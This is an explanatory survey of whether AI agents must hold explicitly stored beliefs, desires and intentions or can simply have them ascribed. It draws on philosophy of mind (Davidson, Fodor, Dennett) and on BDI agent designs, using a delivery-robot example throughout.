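# Whether AI agents must store beliefs and desires or can have them ascribed

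## The question and the terms it needs

Belief and desire are the states of mind that people mention most often when they explain what somebody did. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Sydney walks to the fridge because she thinks there is beer in it and she wants some. Philosophers use "believe" to mean simply taking something to be true. A belief in this sense need not be solemn or uncertain, and a person can hold it without thinking about it at the time.

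People also describe AI agents as having beliefs and desires. An AI agent is a program, or a robot that runs one, that takes in information about its surroundings and acts to bring something about. Its users will say that it thinks the file is in another folder or wants to finish the job. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what would make such a remark true. Some hold that the agent must contain stored states that function as beliefs and desires. Others think it is enough that ascribing beliefs and desires to the agent predicts its behaviour well. A third position is that beliefs are not separable parts of any mind, including human minds. The dispute matters in practice because anyone who wants to check whether an agent is honest, or what it is trying to achieve, has to know what sort of fact to look for.

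### How a belief and a desire explain an action

Belief and desire are *propositional attitudes*, mental states directed at a proposition. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, so "snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the general form of a report of such a state as "S A that P", where S is a subject, A is an attitude and P is a proposition. An example is "Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life". Another person may have a different attitude to the same proposition, such as doubt or fear.

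Belief and desire differ in whether the mind has to match the world or the world has to match the mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* uses the standard term for this difference, "direction of fit". A belief is supposed to fit the world, so a person who believes that it is raining on a dry day is mistaken. A person who wants rain on a dry day has made no mistake, because the world has to change to fit the desire. Both attitudes have numerical counterparts. Credence is degree of belief, such as a probability of 0.25 that it will rain today, and utility measures how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another.

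Desires also show in feeling and thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She will typically make herself a cup, and she will feel the urge for tea if she cannot have it straight away. When people say that a machine wants something, they mostly have its actions in mind.

The standard account of how beliefs and desires combine comes from a 1963 essay by the American philosopher Donald Davidson, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson 2001). Davidson held that anyone who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" towards actions of some kind (a desire, a value, a sense of duty, even a passing whim) and a belief that this action is of that kind. He called the pair the primary reason. In his example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, warns a prowler that somebody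 is home. These are four descriptions of one action. The man's desire to have the light on explains why he flipped the switch, but it gives him no reason to warn the prowler. A belief and a desire therefore explain an action only under some descriptions of it. This matters for machines too, because an observer has to choose a description before asking for the reason.

Davidson added that the primary reason is the cause of the action. A person can have a reason to do something, yet do it for a different reason. For example, an office worker may want exercise and know that the stairs provide it, yet have taken them today only because the lift was broken. Davidson thought ordinary causation was the best available account of that "because". For much of the twentieth century, philosophers influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein and Elizabeth Anscombe had instead held that to give a reason was to make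 sense of an action or to justify it. Davidson's view has since become dominant.

The claim that reasons cause actions does not settle the question in favour of stored states, even if the cause must be somewhere inside the agent. Davidson accepted that reasons are causes without accepting that beliefs are separate items in storage. He is one of the best-known defenders of the idea that a creature has beliefs if an observer could in principle make sense of its behaviour by ascribing them.

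Neither a belief nor a desire explains much behaviour by itself. A woman who expects rain will take an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry and thinks the umbrella will keep the rain off. If she wanted something different, the same beliefs would lead to different behaviour.

### A delivery robot built three ways

Suppose a robot carries parcels around an office. When its battery runs low, it interrupts its rounds, drives to a charger beside the lift, charges fully and then resumes them. Three firms sell such a robot, and each builds it differently.

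The robot from the first firm works from a list of sentences and a list of goals. The sentences include "the battery is at 18 per cent" and "the charger is beside the lift". The goals include "parcel 7 is in room 12" and "the battery does not run out". A planning program reads both lists, searches for actions whose expected results match the goals, and sends commands to the wheels. If a technician changes the 18 to an 80 by hand, the robot keeps delivering until a new reading corrects the entry.

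The second firm uses a *neural network*, a program made up of many simple units with connections between them. Each connection multiplies the number passing along it by a strength, called a *weight*. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them little by little over a very large number of examples or trials until the outputs are good. The *activations* are the numbers the units take on while the network processes a particular input, so they change from moment to moment, whereas the weights normally stay fixed after training. This robot's network takes in the camera image, the battery voltage and the delivery orders, and it outputs wheel commands. The firm trained it by rewarding deliveries and penalising flat batteries, without any engineer writing down a sentence about the charger.

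The third firm uses simple routines that compete for control of the wheels. One pulls the robot towards the next delivery, another pushes it away from obstacles, and another pulls it towards a radio beacon on the charger, more strongly as the battery voltage falls. The strongest routine at any moment steers the robot. There is no planner, and no routine monitors the others.

An agent's *policy* is the rule that determines, for anything the agent may have observed, what it does next or how likely it is to take each available action. Each of these robots has a policy, and in the second firm's robot the network is the policy. A *language model* is a neural network trained on text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Developers usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. When they connect its output to other programs, so that some of the text it produces works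 as commands, the language model becomes the policy of an agent.

In ordinary use, nobody in the office could tell the three robots apart. They all turn towards the lift at the same level of charge, and a passer-by would say that any of them knows its battery is low and wants to recharge. What does each robot believe about its battery?

In the list-based robot, we can point to the entry that reads 18 per cent. This is harder in the network. Some activations will certainly differ when the voltage drops, since voltage is one of the inputs, but we would have to investigate whether any of them carries the content *the battery is low* and whether the rest of the network uses it as such. In the robot with competing routines, a falling voltage does little more than strengthen one pull over the others.

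In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers suggests that even a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is now 60 degrees and has the goal that it be 70. He proposes to count such states as "generalized propositional attitudes" without first deciding whether the thermostat has a mind, which offers a way to address objections to using the word "belief" here. The question about the robots is meant in the same modest sense and does not depend on whether they are conscious.

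It also matters which attitude a machine has, not just what its inner states are about. If "the battery is full" is among the list-based robot's sentences, the robot stays on its rounds, but if the same words are among its goals, it heads for the charger. Chalmers similarly distinguishes an AI system's believing that a war has broken out from its having a war as its goal, though the proposition is the same in both cases.

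### Explicit representation and implicit belief

An *explicit representation* is a distinct inner state that carries a given content and that the system's own processes read and use. For example, the stored entry giving the battery level as 18 per cent qualifies because the planner uses it, but a programmer's note about the battery in the code does not, however clearly worded, if the program never reads it.

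Such a state does not have to look like a sentence. Some philosophers think human beliefs are more like maps, and each format has drawbacks. If the list-based robot had a floor plan instead of sentences, moving the charger on the plan would immediately change its distance from every room, whereas with sentences the robot has to work out each consequence. But a list can include just the sentence "there is a charger somewhere on this floor", while a map can hardly show the charger without putting it in a particular place.

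An *implicit belief* is one that an agent can be said to have although no separate inner state carries its content. In the usual example, someone who believes that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on, and it is hardly plausible that she stores each of these beliefs separately. Daniel Dennett proposed that an agent implicitly believes whatever it could quickly derive from its explicit beliefs. By that test, the list-based robot implicitly believes that its battery is below 19 per cent, and below 20. But quickness comes in degrees, so the test draws no sharp line between what an agent implicitly believes and what it could merely work out.

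An agent can also have a habit that is neither stored as an instruction nor quickly derivable from what is stored. Dennett and Jerry Fodor both discussed a chess program that nearly always brings its queen out early, although its code contains no such instruction and nothing from which one quickly follows. The habit is a by-product of many other rules. A delivery robot could have a similar habit. Suppose the morning round drains the battery by noon, so the list-based robot always charges over lunch, when nobody has parcels to send. Neither of its lists mentions lunch. Does it believe that lunchtime is the time to charge? Most philosophers would not attribute such a belief to an existing chess program, but a person could show the same pattern, and then the belief is harder to deny. Someone who thinks that beliefs are stored states, but says yes here because of the pattern alone, has conceded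 a good deal to those who think that only the pattern matters.

This report does not use "implicit" in the psychological sense, for attitudes that show up in reaction-time tests and clash with what people sincerely say. An explicit belief also need not be active at the moment. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France, and beliefs held in this way are called standing beliefs. Chalmers locates a neural network's active attitudes in its activations and its standing ones in its weights. If the network robot has beliefs at all, its belief that the battery is low right now would be in its activations, and its knowledge of where the charger stands would be somewhere in its weights.

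### Three views and three questions

On the *component view*, beliefs and desires are stored inner states that cause behaviour. Philosophers call this representationalism. In Fodor's version, the states are sentences in a language of thought.

On the *ascription view*, an agent has the beliefs and desires that best predict and explain its behaviour when ascribed to it. Dennett defended this view in philosophy, and the computer scientist John McCarthy defended it in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). In its strong form, *instrumentalism*, the ascriptions are useful tools and there is no further fact about the agent's attitudes. In its milder form, *interpretationism*, really having an attitude consists in being well predicted in this way.

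According to the AI researcher Marvin Minsky's *society view*, a mind consists of many simple processes. On this view, no single process holds a belief, and no separable set of processes is a belief. Minsky called these processes "agents", but *subagents* is clearer now that whole AI systems are also called agents.

All three are answers to the question of what it is to have a belief. People often confuse that question with the questions of what an engineer should build and how an observer can find out what a system believes. Answering one of these questions may not settle the others.

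McCarthy was ready to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat. *Agents as Intentional Systems*, a page from a survey of agent theory, quotes him as saying that such ascription is most straightforward for machines of known structure and most useful where the structure is incompletely known. Yet he spent much of his career on programs that hold what they know as sentences of logic and reason from them. These positions are consistent, because an engineer may think that the robot with competing routines has beliefs as much as its rivals do and still prefer the list, which a technician can read and correct. Someone who accepts the component view may likewise build the network because it copes better with crowded corridors, but decline to say that it believes anything until there is evidence of the right inner states. The success or failure of a way of building agents therefore does not by itself refute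 a view of what belief is.

What counts as evidence of a belief is a separate question from what a belief is. A defender of stored states can treat behaviour as good evidence of belief, much as a doctor treats fever as evidence of infection without equating the two. An interpretationist, in turn, has good reason to examine a machine's internals. Chalmers distinguishes behavioural interpretability, which works from a system's inputs and outputs, from mechanistic interpretability, which works from its internal mechanisms. Davidson and David Lewis differed in a similar way in the 1970s, when both asked how one might work out a stranger's beliefs, desires and meanings from scratch. Davidson allowed the interpreter only facts about behaviour, while Lewis allowed all the physical facts about the person.

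Finally, suppose the caretaker moves the charger to the far end of the corridor overnight. The list-based robot drives to the lift and stops in front of a bare wall. The robot with competing routines follows the beacon to the new spot. The network's behavior depends on whether its training included a charger that moved, and an engineer might find out what it does by testing it or by studying its weights. An interpretationist can agree that the robots had different beliefs about the charger even before it moved, because they were already disposed to act differently if it did. On this view, it doesn't matter whether any of them had stored a sentence about the charger.

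## The case that beliefs and desires are stored components

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that human minds work rather like the list-based robot. He set out the idea in *The Language of Thought* (1975) and refined it in *Psychosemantics* (1987), and both supporters and critics of the component view still start from his version. On his account, people think in an inner language, often called Mentalese, whose words combine into sentences. The meaning of each sentence depends on what its words mean and how they fit together. Nobody speaks this language, and Fodor held that nobody learns it either. Its sentences are physical states of the brain, much as the robot's sentences are physical states of a memory chip.

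### Inner sentences and the belief box

Klempner (1997), in *A Defense of Intentional Realism*, quotes Fodor's best-known formulation, that "having a propositional attitude is being in some computational relation to an internal representation". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* defines belief this way: a person X believes that p if and only if there is some inner sentence S such that S means that p and X stands in the belief relation to S. The definition of desire is the same, except that X stands in the desire relation to S.

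X's relation to the sentence S counts as belief because of how she uses S. She draws conclusions from it and relies on it when she chooses a means to something she wants. A desire sentence instead sets what her plans aim at. Using a metaphor that goes back to Stephen Schiffer, philosophers say that X has one sentence in her "belief box" and another in her "desire box". To have a sentence in the belief box is just to use it as a belief, and neither box is a place in the brain.

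Fodor also claimed that thinking is a sequence of inner sentences in which earlier ones cause later ones. Suppose Mary walks to the refrigerator because she wants orange juice and believes there is some inside. A bare version of her reasoning needs two beliefs, "juice is in the refrigerator" and "if juice is in the refrigerator and I go to the refrigerator, I drink juice", and one desire, "I drink juice". The reasoning could then run as follows.

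1. A process compares the desire with the last part of each "if" sentence in the belief box and finds a match.
2. The matching sentence has two conditions. The process finds the first, "juice is in the refrigerator", among Mary's beliefs and strikes it out. This leaves a new belief, "if I go to the refrigerator, I drink juice".
3. The other condition, "I go to the refrigerator", is not among her beliefs, but she could make it true. The process copies it into the desire box.
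4. Mary can walk to the refrigerator without further planning, so the new sentence serves as a command to her legs.

A realistic version would also weigh how likely the juice is to be there and how much Mary would rather stay on the sofa. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes belief sentences as interacting "decision-theoretically" with desires. But even in the simple version, every step depends only on the shapes of the sentences, which is what Fodor cared about. The process matches and copies strings, and it would work equally well on sentences about car keys and a drawer.

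Fodor thought this explained how a physical thing can be rational. Logicians had shown that rules about the shapes of sentences can be used to reliably derive true sentences from other true sentences, and in 1936 Alan Turing had described a machine that could follow such rules. If the brain is a machine of this kind, Mary's thoughts can follow one another sensibly even though nothing in her head interprets them.

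### Thoughts made from reusable parts

One of Fodor's arguments for inner sentences is that thought is *productive*, meaning that there seems to be no limit to the number of different thoughts a person could have. Anyone who can think that Mary gave the test tube to John's daughter can think that she gave it to John's daughter's daughter, and so on, limited only by memory and patience. A finite stock of inner words with rules for combining them would explain this. However, the unlimited capacity is an idealisation, since nobody ever has more than a finite number of thoughts, and a sceptic can decline to explain it. According to Klempner, this is why Fodor did not want to rely on productivity.

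He put more weight on *systematicity*. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, whether or not they believe either. Being able to think the first does not guarantee being able to think that whales are mammals. If the first thought is an inner sentence with three words, the second needs only the same words in another order. A tourist who has memorised whole sentences from a phrase book could easily know one of the two sentences and not the other, but people do not seem to think like that. Inference is similarly regular. Someone who can infer "p" from "p and q" can do so whatever p and q are about, and a single operation that detaches one half of an "and" sentence would explain this.

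These arguments support representations with reusable parts more than they support sentences in particular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief points out that a system of maps that can show the river north of the mountain can normally also show the mountain north of the river. But maps do seem to lack logical operations. The negation of a map is not a map, and it is hard to imagine a map of the belief that if Plácido Domingo does not sing, either Gustavo Dudamel will conduct or the concert is off. Beliefs with "if", "not" and "or" are therefore better evidence for inner sentences than the John and Mary example is.

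Some critics explain systematicity without inner structure. Terence Horgan and John Tienson stressed that survival depends on tracking objects whose properties keep changing, and a creature that could register the lion behind the antelope but never the antelope behind the lion would be less likely to survive. Andy Clark traced systematicity to the way people ascribe thoughts. On this approach, we would hesitate to credit anyone with the thought that John loves Mary if she could not understand the thought that Mary loves John. Both proposals are plausible, but neither describes a mechanism. Something in the brain still has to produce the flexible behaviour that helps the animal survive or justifies the ascription, and a defender of inner sentences can propose that they produce it.

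### Fodor and Pylyshyn on neural networks

In 1988 Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used systematicity to argue against the connectionists, who hoped that neural networks would replace models in which the mind manipulates symbols according to rules. They objected that an engineer could build a network that can represent John as loving Mary but not Mary as loving John just as easily as one that can represent both. They did not claim that a network could never be systematic, but they regarded systematicity as a psychological law and so wanted a theory on which it had to hold. In their view, connectionists who added inner sentences to secure that result would only be describing how a brain implements the older kind of model.

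Several replies granted that thoughts have constituents but denied that the constituents must be literal parts of the state that carries the thought. Paul Smolensky's version uses vectors, which are lists of numbers. There is one vector for each role (the lover and the loved) and one for each person. To encode "John loves Mary", multiply every number in the lover vector by every number in John's, do the same for the loved vector and Mary's, and add the two resulting tables:

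T = lover ⊗ John + loved ⊗ Mary

The symbol ⊗ stands for this kind of multiplication. John's vector need not appear anywhere in T, but a further calculation with the role vectors recovers it if they are suitably chosen.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that constituents of this sort could not replace the classical explanation, in which mechanical operations respond to parts that are actually present. David Chalmers, and separately Lars Niklasson and Tim van Gelder, argued that networks can operate directly on such encodings in ways that respect their structure. Murat Aydede concluded instead that such a network might be another physical form of a language of thought. If he is right, the network robot could have inner sentences even though a technician would find no entry to read.

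Later experiments tested what networks learn when nobody builds the structure in. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni (2018), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, trained networks to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. Networks trained on "jump" only on its own almost always failed on commands such as "jump twice". In 2023 the same researchers trained a network on a long series of small invented languages, to teach it to work out new words from a few examples. It then combined new words about as well as people did, though it still failed when the right answer was longer than any in its training. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The best game in town*, cite a 2022 study by Colin Conwell and Tomer Ullman, which found that the image generator DALL-E 2 could not reliably distinguish "a spoon in a cup" from "a cup on a spoon". That failure does not show how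 later systems would perform, and Quilty-Dunn and colleagues make no claim about what networks can never do.

The 2023 result makes it harder to maintain that systematic behaviour requires an architecture with built-in symbols. It also suggests that a law-like regularity might come from training that rewards recombination. Fodor and Pylyshyn could answer that the training had led the network to implement inner sentences. Good test scores do not rule this out, so researchers who want to settle the question have to look inside the network, for instance with probes.

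### One belief among many as the cause

The office worker who took the stairs had two reasons, the broken lift and the exercise, but acted on only one. Fodor's picture gives this a clear meaning. The sentence about the lift entered the process that led to her action, while the sentence about exercise was not used. Fodor wrote that if his wanting something was not literally a cause of his reaching for it, then nearly everything he believed was false and "it's the end of the world".

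Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher who opposes the view, states its commitments in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025). On this view, someone who believes that p normally has a representation of p in her mind, and the representation is either there or not, with hardly any cases in between. Beliefs and desires cause rational action because of their particular contents, and the action comes from specific beliefs and desires rather than closely related ones. The stairs example gets its force from this last commitment, but the commitment is risky. William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued that certain neural networks contain no such separate causes.

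The worker's case may not require inner sentences. Klempner thinks that beliefs cause actions but that there is no language of thought. She agrees with Daniel Dennett that having a belief is being disposed to behave in certain ways under certain conditions. A view like hers can often identify the reason the worker acted on by considering what the worker would have done if things had been different. If the worker would have taken the lift had it been working, she took the stairs because it was broken.

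This method fails when either reason would have been enough. Suppose she would have climbed the stairs for exercise even if the lift had been running, but today she didn't think of exercise. The component view still gives a definite answer about which reason she acted on, because only one inner sentence helped cause the climb. Someone who rejects inner sentences has to find another inner difference between the two reasons or deny that there is always a fact about which one a person acted on. Causal explanation supports stored states to the extent that such cases have definite answers.

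Fodor's account also has an internal problem. If mental processes respond only to the shapes of sentences, the fact that Mary's sentence is about juice seems to make no difference to her walk. Yet the argument began from the idea that beliefs cause actions because of what they are about. Fodor worked on this problem for years, and many philosophers find his solution unconvincing. Tyler Burge, Christopher Peacocke and others hold that mental processes can be sensitive to meaning as well as shape. They keep the stored representations but give up Fodor's explanation of how a machine can be rational.

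### The experimental defence

Fodor's original argument in 1975 was that the best psychology of the time already relied on computations over inner sentences. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues make the same kind of case with newer research. They describe a language of thought by six properties:

- It has discrete constituents, so a mind can drop "square" from "that is a pink square object" and keep the rest.
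- Roles are independent of what fills them. John is the same constituent whether he loves or is loved.
- Predicates apply to arguments, as in "John smokes", and the result is true or false.
- It contains logical operators such as "not", "and", "or" and "if".
- Its sentences are available for inference, automatically and without help from a spoken language.
- Its symbols can be abstract. One can stand for bottles without specifying any shape or colour.

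A system may have some of these properties and lack others, but the language-of-thought hypothesis predicts that they tend to occur together, which would be surprising without a language of thought.

Some of the evidence comes from games with cups. When an experimenter hides a treat in one of two cups and shows that one is empty, many animals and two-year-olds choose the other. This looks like reasoning from "A or B" and "not A" to "B", but Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey pointed out that a child could succeed with two unconnected thoughts, "maybe it's in A" and "maybe it's in B", by dropping the first. They therefore used four cups in two pairs, with one reward hidden in each pair. When one cup turns out to be empty, a child with unconnected thoughts still has three cups to choose from, but a child who has linked the pair with "or" knows that the other cup in that pair holds a reward. Children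 of two and a half, who manage the two-cup game, failed the four-cup game. Three-year-olds and five-year-olds succeeded, and so did a grey parrot called Griffin, who chose the right cup on nearly every trial of a modified version in which guessing would have been right 33 per cent of the time.

The parrot's success is more striking because he has no human language in the ordinary sense, but it does not establish that he has an inner "or" and "not". Brian Leahy and Carey proposed that a child or animal can solve such tasks by simulating one possibility after another. In reply, Quilty-Dunn and colleagues point to an experiment in which chimpanzees pulled two ropes when the food might have been in either of two boxes, but only one when they could see where it was. That suggests they kept both possibilities in mind at once, but a creature could do so without a symbol for "or".

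Another experiment tested quick, automatic attitudes, which many psychologists explain by association. Benedek Kurdi and Yarrow Dunham told participants that if they saw a green circle, they could conclude that someone named Ibbonif was trustworthy, and if they saw a purple pentagon, they could conclude that he was malicious. Because Ibbonif's name appeared with one good word and one bad word, association alone should have left participants neutral toward him. They then saw one of the shapes, and their responses on a test of automatic attitudes matched the conclusion that shape supported. Participants who read the sentence about malice but then saw no shape formed no bad impression. In another version, no conclusion about Ibbonif followed logically from the information, and only participants who had accepted the relevant fallacy in a control question changed their attitudes.

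These results are hard to explain by association alone, especially the last, because the same words had different effects on people who reasoned differently. The results are weaker evidence for an inner language independent of spoken language, because the participants received the conditionals as English sentences.

Psychologists and philosophers replied to the article in the same journal. Lupyan (2023), in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, argued that discrete constituents, role-filler independence and logical operators fit actual human cognition poorly, and that the hypothesis describes how people ought to think. Joshua Hartshorne and his co-authors accepted language-like representations but thought it impossible to understand them apart from the mind's other processes. Another reply was that talk of a language of thought is sometimes a useful abstraction from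 processes that do not fully meet its requirements. Instrumentalists take much the same view of talk about beliefs.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues claim only that many of the mind's systems use language-like formats, alongside images and associations. They may well be right, but much of their evidence concerns perception and rapid reasoning. All of it could be sound even if most of a person's beliefs were not stored as individual sentences in the mind.

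### Beliefs that nobody has stored

Implicit beliefs, such as the belief that zebras do not wear overcoats in the wild, are an obvious difficulty for Fodor's account. Schwitzgebel illustrates the scale of the problem with Cynthia, who has some beer in her refrigerator. Her beliefs about the beer can vary in features such as its location, price, brand and number. With nine such features and ten possible values for each, she has a billion closely related beliefs. If she stored only one per cent of them, she would have ten million stored sentences about the beer.

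The usual reply relies on the test of quick derivation. Cynthia stores a few beliefs, perhaps "there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door" and some facts about Lucky Lager and refrigerators, and she can quickly derive the rest from them.

The reply makes beliefs with their own sentences rare, though they were meant to be the standard case. The test also counts too many things as beliefs. A number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is. Anyone who knows this can quickly see that 112 is not divisible by 3, since its digits add up to 4, but it would be odd to say that she believed this before adding them. In standard logic, everything follows from a contradiction in a few steps, so the test would also imply that a person with two contradictory beliefs implicitly believes everything. A defender could restrict which derivations count, but would need to justify the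 restriction by more than the fact that it gives the right list of beliefs.

Schwitzgebel adds that nobody knows how to find the boundary of the core. Cynthia might store the belief that there is beer in the refrigerator and derive the belief that there is Lucky Lager, or the other way round. Timing her answers to questions about each may not settle which she stores, because differences could come from how long she takes to process the words. Ordinary ascriptions of belief do not distinguish the two cases either.

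Fodor's own reply was narrower. He restricted his definition to core cases, in which a belief is an active cause in some mental process. His slogan was "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". The definition does not apply to the belief about zebras while it is idle, and the person forms the sentence when the question comes up. Chandler (2000), in *On Being Inexplicit*, reports Fodor's comparison with water. People called all sorts of liquids water until chemists discovered that H₂O was what quenched thirst, and impure samples then came to count as derivative. Fodor expected a mature psychology to treat unstored beliefs the same way.

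This avoids having to say that anyone believed all along that 112 is not divisible by 3. But some unstored beliefs do seem to explain behaviour. Chandler discusses Fred Dretske's example of a hungry rat that has learned to press a lever when a red light flashes, because food then appears. The rat has one inner state that registers the light and another that goes with wanting food, but on Dretske's account it has none with the content that pressing the lever when the light flashes brings food. Yet an observer would naturally cite that belief to explain why the rat pressed the lever. Fodor could say that the connection is a rule in the rat's machinery and not one of its beliefs, which is how he answered Dennett about the chess program and its queen. He would then have to accept that some everyday explanations by belief cite something that is not a belief. A complete list of the rat's stored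 beliefs and desires would include that the light was on and that the rat wanted food, but it would not explain why the rat pressed the lever.

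## How agents with explicit stores of beliefs and goals work

Whether the rat believes that the lever brings food depends partly on where one draws the line between its beliefs and its machinery. The engineer of an AI agent can draw that line herself, because she decides what goes into the agent's stores and what goes into the program that reads them. The best-known design with explicit stores is the *BDI agent*, which keeps separate data structures for beliefs, desires and intentions. A BDI version of the rat would store the plan "when the light flashes, press the lever to get food." Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff (*BDI Agents*, 1995), who did much to turn the idea into working systems, describe such plans as a special form of belief.

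### Why intentions have a store of their own

*Agents as Intentional Systems* suggests that describing an agent takes at least one attitude that carries information and at least one that guides action. Belief and desire would be enough for that. The third store, for intentions, goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in 1987 that intentions have a distinct role in practical reasoning and do not reduce to beliefs and desires. Suppose a woman has to travel tomorrow and likes both the train and the car. Once she intends to take the train, she stops comparing them and works out when to leave for the station. She would reconsider if she heard about a strike, but not if she just happened to think about how comfortable the car is.

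Rao and Georgeff give an engineering argument for stored beliefs, using air traffic as their example. A program that puts landing aircraft in order receives wind readings from some of the aircraft. Each reading covers only part of the wind field, so some component has to store the information and update it as new readings arrive. They call that component the system's beliefs, whether it is a variable, a database or a set of logical formulas. The program also needs information about its objectives and their priorities, which they call its desires. They think a program could generate its desires when it needs them, but has to store its beliefs. If they are right, the argument for stored states is stronger for belief than for desire. Even for belief, it shows only that the agent needs some kind of memory, which a neural network could also have, and not that each belief needs its own entry.

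An agent needs intentions because the world changes while the agent is calculating or acting. Suppose the program has settled on a landing order and the wind shifts. Under classical decision theory, the program would choose again from scratch after every change, and the wind could shift again before it finished. An ordinary computer program would follow the old order to the end. To do something in between, the agent needs a record of its chosen course of action, called its intentions, which it keeps to until something significant happens.

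An agent's designer decides how easily it gives up an intention. Rao and Georgeff distinguish three kinds of commitment. A blindly committed robot on its way to the charger refuses any change to its beliefs or desires that would conflict with going there. A single-minded robot lets its beliefs change and gives up the trip if it comes to believe that charging there is impossible. An open-minded robot also gives up the trip if its desires change, for instance because a technician has cancelled the round. Rao and Georgeff do not claim that any one of these is correct for every application.

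Their own example was OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport using live radar data. It had one agent for each arriving aircraft and several for the airport, with up to seventy or eighty running at once. The agent that set the landing order was single-minded, meaning that it kept to its schedule until it believed that all the aircraft had landed in that order, or no longer believed that the next one could arrive on time. If the wind changed but every arrival time was still achievable, it did not recalculate.

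Rao and Georgeff also gave these attitudes a formal meaning. They start from a decision tree in which some branches are the agent's choices and others are chance events. They split the tree at each chance event, such as whether the charger is free or occupied, to get separate trees that contain only choices. Each tree is a possible world. The agent believes whatever holds in every world it regards as possible. Its desires depend on the payoffs attached to the paths through those worlds, and its intentions include only the best paths. In this logic an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, so one that believes there are eight planets also believes every theorem about the number eight. No working program could store all these consequences or derive them in time.

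### The cycle in the delivery robot

A BDI program runs in a loop. Suppose the first firm's robot is a BDI agent carrying parcel 7 down the corridor. Its stores might contain the following.

| Store | Contents |
|---|---|
| Beliefs | The battery is at 21 per cent. The charger is beside the lift. Parcel 7 is on board. The robot is outside room 9. |
| Desires | Parcel 7 is in room 12. The battery does not run out. |
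| Intentions | Deliver parcel 7 (current step: drive to room 12). |

The robot also has a library of plans that its programmers wrote. Each plan has a trigger, a precondition and a body. The recharging plan has the trigger "the battery falls below 20 per cent", the precondition "the charger has a known location" and the body "drive there, dock, wait until full". A second plan has the same trigger, but its precondition is that a technician is on the floor and its body is to call for a fresh battery.

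1. The robot senses. The battery gauge reads 18 per cent, and the reading joins a queue of events.
2. It revises its beliefs. The program replaces "the battery is at 21 per cent" with "the battery is at 18 per cent".
3. It generates options. The program looks for plans whose trigger matches the event and finds both of them. It then checks the preconditions against the belief store. There is an entry for the charger's location but none for a technician, so only the recharging plan is left.
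4. It filters the options. The robot cannot drive to room 12 and to the lift at once. A rule gives the battery priority below 20 per cent, so the recharging plan passes.
5. It commits. The program adds recharging to the intentions and suspends the delivery.
6. It acts, by sending the wheels the first command of the drive to the lift.
7. It reconsiders. The program would now remove any intention that the robot had fulfilled or could no longer fulfil. Neither applies, so the loop starts again.

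During the next few hundred turns of the loop, the robot drives to the lift without reconsidering whether to deliver the parcel or recharge. But the caretaker moved the charger overnight, so the robot's belief that it is at the lift is false. The robot can't discover this from a distance. The false belief passes every precondition check because the program compares preconditions with the belief store, not with the corridor. At the lift, the robot tries to dock and detects no contact.

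The robot's next action depends on what its programmers foresaw. If they wrote no rule that a failed docking removes the belief about the charger's location, the robot may keep trying to dock with the wall. With that rule, a single-minded robot drops its intention, because it no longer believes that it can recharge there. Its store still contains the desire that the battery not run out. If it has a plan for searching the corridor, it adopts the plan, finds the charger at the far end and adds a belief about the new location. Otherwise, it stands by the lift until the battery is empty.

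### Proving what to do or looking it up

The third and fourth steps are the hard ones, and designers have handled them in two ways. One is to write the beliefs, desires and intentions as formulas of logic and have a theorem prover work out what follows from them. The Artimis system of the 1990s worked this way. It held spoken conversations with people looking for information, where a short pause does little harm. The advantage is that the programmer knows exactly what each formula means and what the agent may conclude from it. However, Rao and Georgeff point out that a proof can take unlimited time, during which the agent does nothing. They accepted using a theorem prover to study an agent's behaviour in advance, but not to run the agent.

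The other way is procedural. The Procedural Reasoning System, which Georgeff and others began developing in the 1980s, and its successor dMARS matched events to ready-made plans, much as the robot does. This is faster because a programmer has done most of the reasoning beforehand. It also limits what the stores can contain. In the simplified version that Rao and Georgeff describe, the belief store holds only simple facts about the present, with no "or" and no "if". The robot could store "parcel 7 is in room 12" but not "parcel 7 is in room 12 or room 14". Conditional knowledge goes into the plans. An intention is a stack of half-finished plans, with the current step on top, rather than a sentence.

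This practical design therefore differs from Fodor's inner sentences. It still represents beliefs explicitly, but those beliefs lack two of the logical operators that provided the strongest argument for a language of thought.

### What the stores are good for, and where they fail

Rao and Georgeff did not think an agent must have such stores to have beliefs. They wrote that a system specified in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions need not contain an identifiable data structure for each. Some other designers used the three terms only to specify an agent and then built it without the stores. Rao and Georgeff kept the stores because they found them useful when an agent has to communicate with people or other programs, and because they expected them to make a system easier to build, maintain and verify.

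Explicit stores make an agent's behaviour easier to explain and change. If a delivery robot heads for the lift with an undelivered parcel, someone can look up the reason in its stored beliefs and goals. If its charger has moved, a technician can correct one entry. A programmer can add a plan for a new situation without changing the others. Rao and Georgeff report that when plans replaced rules written in FORTRAN in an air-combat simulation, the time needed to change the pilots' tactics fell from two months to less than a day. This figure comes from the developers and covers only one system, but an improvement of this size is plausible when users no longer need a programmer for each change.

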